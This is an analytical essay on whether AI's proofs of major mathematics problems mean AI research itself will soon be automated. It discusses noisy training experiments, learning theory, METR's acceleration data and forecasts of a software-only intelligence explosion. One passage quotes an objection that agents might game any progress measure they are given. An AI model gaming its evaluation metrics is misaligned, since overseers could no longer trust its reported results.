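The philosopher Toby Ord sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. Some mathematicians expect that gap to matter even if AI can prove almost anything. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, imagines a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls, though he stresses that this is not a prediction. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, suggests that when proofs are easy to produce, people may keep the role of deciding which mathematics is worth doing.

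### The inference to AI research

Dwarkesh Patel accepts Ord's point. AI had already solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, without being able to ask powerful questions. But *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published a week before the Riemann proof, argues that the ability to solve problems in this way is more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and a proof matters partly for the theory it leads to. AI companies mainly want to know whether a training recipe produces a better model, and Patel notes that deep learning has advanced without much new theory.

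Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, uses the transformer as his main example. He thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because they already had the parts. If so, an agent that persistently combines ideas from neighbouring fields might find the next design of this kind. The history of attention supports this, but hindsight makes the invention look easier than it was. Researchers in 2015 could have combined their ideas in many other ways, and they would have had to train a model to test each one.

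The Riemann proof led others to a similar conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, thinks its methods should extend to anything with a definite test, including "make AI better at making AI". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his added remark that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki made the comparison more cautiously, writing that an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

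Patel mostly disputes the claim that better successors need new theory, which leaves open whether agents could produce that theory if it were needed. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, worries about this. In a discussion that 张雅琦 summarises in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, he distinguishes research with a measurable goal from open-ended science, in which nobody can specify the goal in advance. When the field was trying to reach intelligence through games, OpenAI's Alec Radford chose instead to predict the next token of large amounts of text. O'Neill attributes that choice to intuition rather than optimisation, and says nobody knows whether AI can make a similar leap.

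### Checking a proof and testing a learning method

Even where the goal is measurable, testing an idea about learning is much harder than checking a proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker went through the entire 17-million-line proof in under 28 minutes. The largest training runs take months. Fast checking also helps developers train models to do mathematics, because reinforcement learning requires scoring a very large number of attempts.

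Training runs are noisy too. Suppose that a new method lowers a small model's loss by δ, and that loss varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of σ. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and a 5% chance of accepting a useless change, an agent needs about

n = 2 × (1.64 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

runs of each method. With illustrative values of σ = 0.003 and δ = 0.002, that is 28 runs. If the improvement were half as large, it would take about 111.

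If the agent tests 1,000 ideas in this way and ten of them work, it will accept about eight good ideas and 50 useless ones. A sound proof checker would accept none of the useless ones. But the agent can repeat the test on the ideas that passed, which would leave about six good ones and two or three useless ones. So with noisy tests, the agent can still make discoveries, but it has to run more tests to find them.

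Scale is a harder problem. A training result directly supports claims only about models like the ones tested, whereas a theorem about all primes holds for numbers that no computer will ever reach. Small cases can mislead even in number theory. Li(x), an estimate of the number of primes up to x, is too high at every large x for which anyone has counted the primes, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often. In machine learning, small tests can also undervalue designs such as the transformer. James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss this handicap for automated researchers in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

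Somebody also has to decide what to measure. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Lean's mathematical library before Alpöge released his proof. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a reader, Cindy Wu, who objects that defining a measure that agents cannot game is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replies that loss on held-out text already measures progress in pretraining, and that other tests would work for any paradigm, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or how quickly a system that has read only text from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

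These are good tests of a finished system, and they would give high scores to a paradigm whose strengths next-token loss might not measure. But each test requires a trained model, so they don't reduce the compute needed for experiments. They also provide little information about why an idea failed, whereas a proof checker can identify the faulty step.

AI research has one advantage over mathematics for agents. A proof with a gap does not establish its theorem, but a training method that saves 3% of compute is useful immediately, even if nobody can explain why it works. Agents can therefore accumulate small, imperfect gains, which someone trying to settle a single conjecture cannot do.

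### Where learning theory resembles mathematics

Theorists can answer some questions about learning with proofs. They can prove how many examples a learner needs under stated assumptions, which functions a network of a given size can represent, or that a faster way of computing attention gives the same result. An agent that is good at mathematics should be good at these proofs. AI has also contributed to theoretical computer science, the field closest to this work. In late November, Anthropic released a proof that solves a problem researchers had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the field's most famous open question (Herbst, 2026, *167 Years, Then a Week*).

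The difficult part is applying the theorem to a real model. Take a learner with one weight, x, and a loss of hx²/2, where h is the curvature. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by (1 − ηh) at each step, so x shrinks to zero if and only if η is between 0 and 2/h. This takes one line to prove, but a language model has billions of weights, and its curvature differs between directions and changes during training, so the theorem does not determine which learning rate will give the best model.

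Proofs can even be misleading about which methods to use in practice. In 2018, researchers proved that the update rule Adam can fail to reach the best answer on a very simple problem. They proposed a corrected version with a better guarantee, but developers largely kept using the original because it worked well in practice. An AI system could prove hundreds of theorems about learning and still need training runs to find out which ones matter. A theory that predicted how methods behave at large scale would be more useful, because agents could then discard most bad ideas without testing them.

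### Whether discoveries have sped up

If success on checkable problems carried over easily to AI research, public records of algorithmic progress should show it. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026), a METR note from August, looked for faster progress in three areas. It found that software vulnerabilities were being discovered much faster. In OpenSSL, a widely used security library, 39 were discovered in just over seven months of 2026, compared with six in all of 2025.

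In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush found a likely but modest acceleration. New papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers need not mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) had found no increase in the number of results per paper. AI solutions to problems on Paul Erdős's long list surged in 2026, but a reliable historical rate for comparison is hard to construct. On five shorter lists, including the Millennium Prize problems, Cunningham and Rush count only three AI solutions that year. In all three, AI disproved a conjecture or constructed a counterexample, which fits the view that AI is better at finding objects than at building theory. This part of their evidence is now out of date. The Navier–Stokes result came in September, and the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the Cohen–Lenstra case are positive theorems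 about infinitely many numbers or fields.

Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in algorithms. They examined seven long-running records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed loss on fixed hardware. The training record, called the nanoGPT speedrun, is the closest of the seven to designing a successor. Five contributions to it were credited to AI, and they accounted for a fairly small share of its progress.

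This result is awkward for Patel's argument, because most of these problems can be scored easily and automatically, and that was evidently not enough. Cunningham and Rush call it a puzzle and suggest that people may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities, or that AI companies keep their algorithmic discoveries secret. Anthropic also limits how much Claude Fable 5 will help outsiders with frontier model development, so public competitions may understate what companies' own agents can do. The rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is consistent with hidden progress, though it doesn't show that agents were responsible. Stronger models have come out in the months since the note was written, so an update would be a good test of whether the gains in mathematics are spreading.

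### Erdil's forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that capable AI researchers would lead to an intelligence explosion. In a conversation with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on November 27, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10–20%. In this scenario, AI systems keep getting more efficient at using a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data, and this loop continues for many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks the existing evidence does not justify much confidence in this scenario. His median date for full automation is 2040.

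Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automatic in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for enormous amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly. He therefore expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that AI that year will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

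His objection doesn't depend on AI being unable to create theory. His example is ten years of progress in six months. If algorithms become three to six times more efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, ten years of progress would make them between 59,000 and 60 million times more efficient. Past researchers made their gains while compute was growing rapidly, and some of those gains appeared only because of that growth. The proofs show that AI can make a lot of progress on a fixed problem by reasoning alone, but they don't show how much more efficient learning can become on fixed hardware and data.
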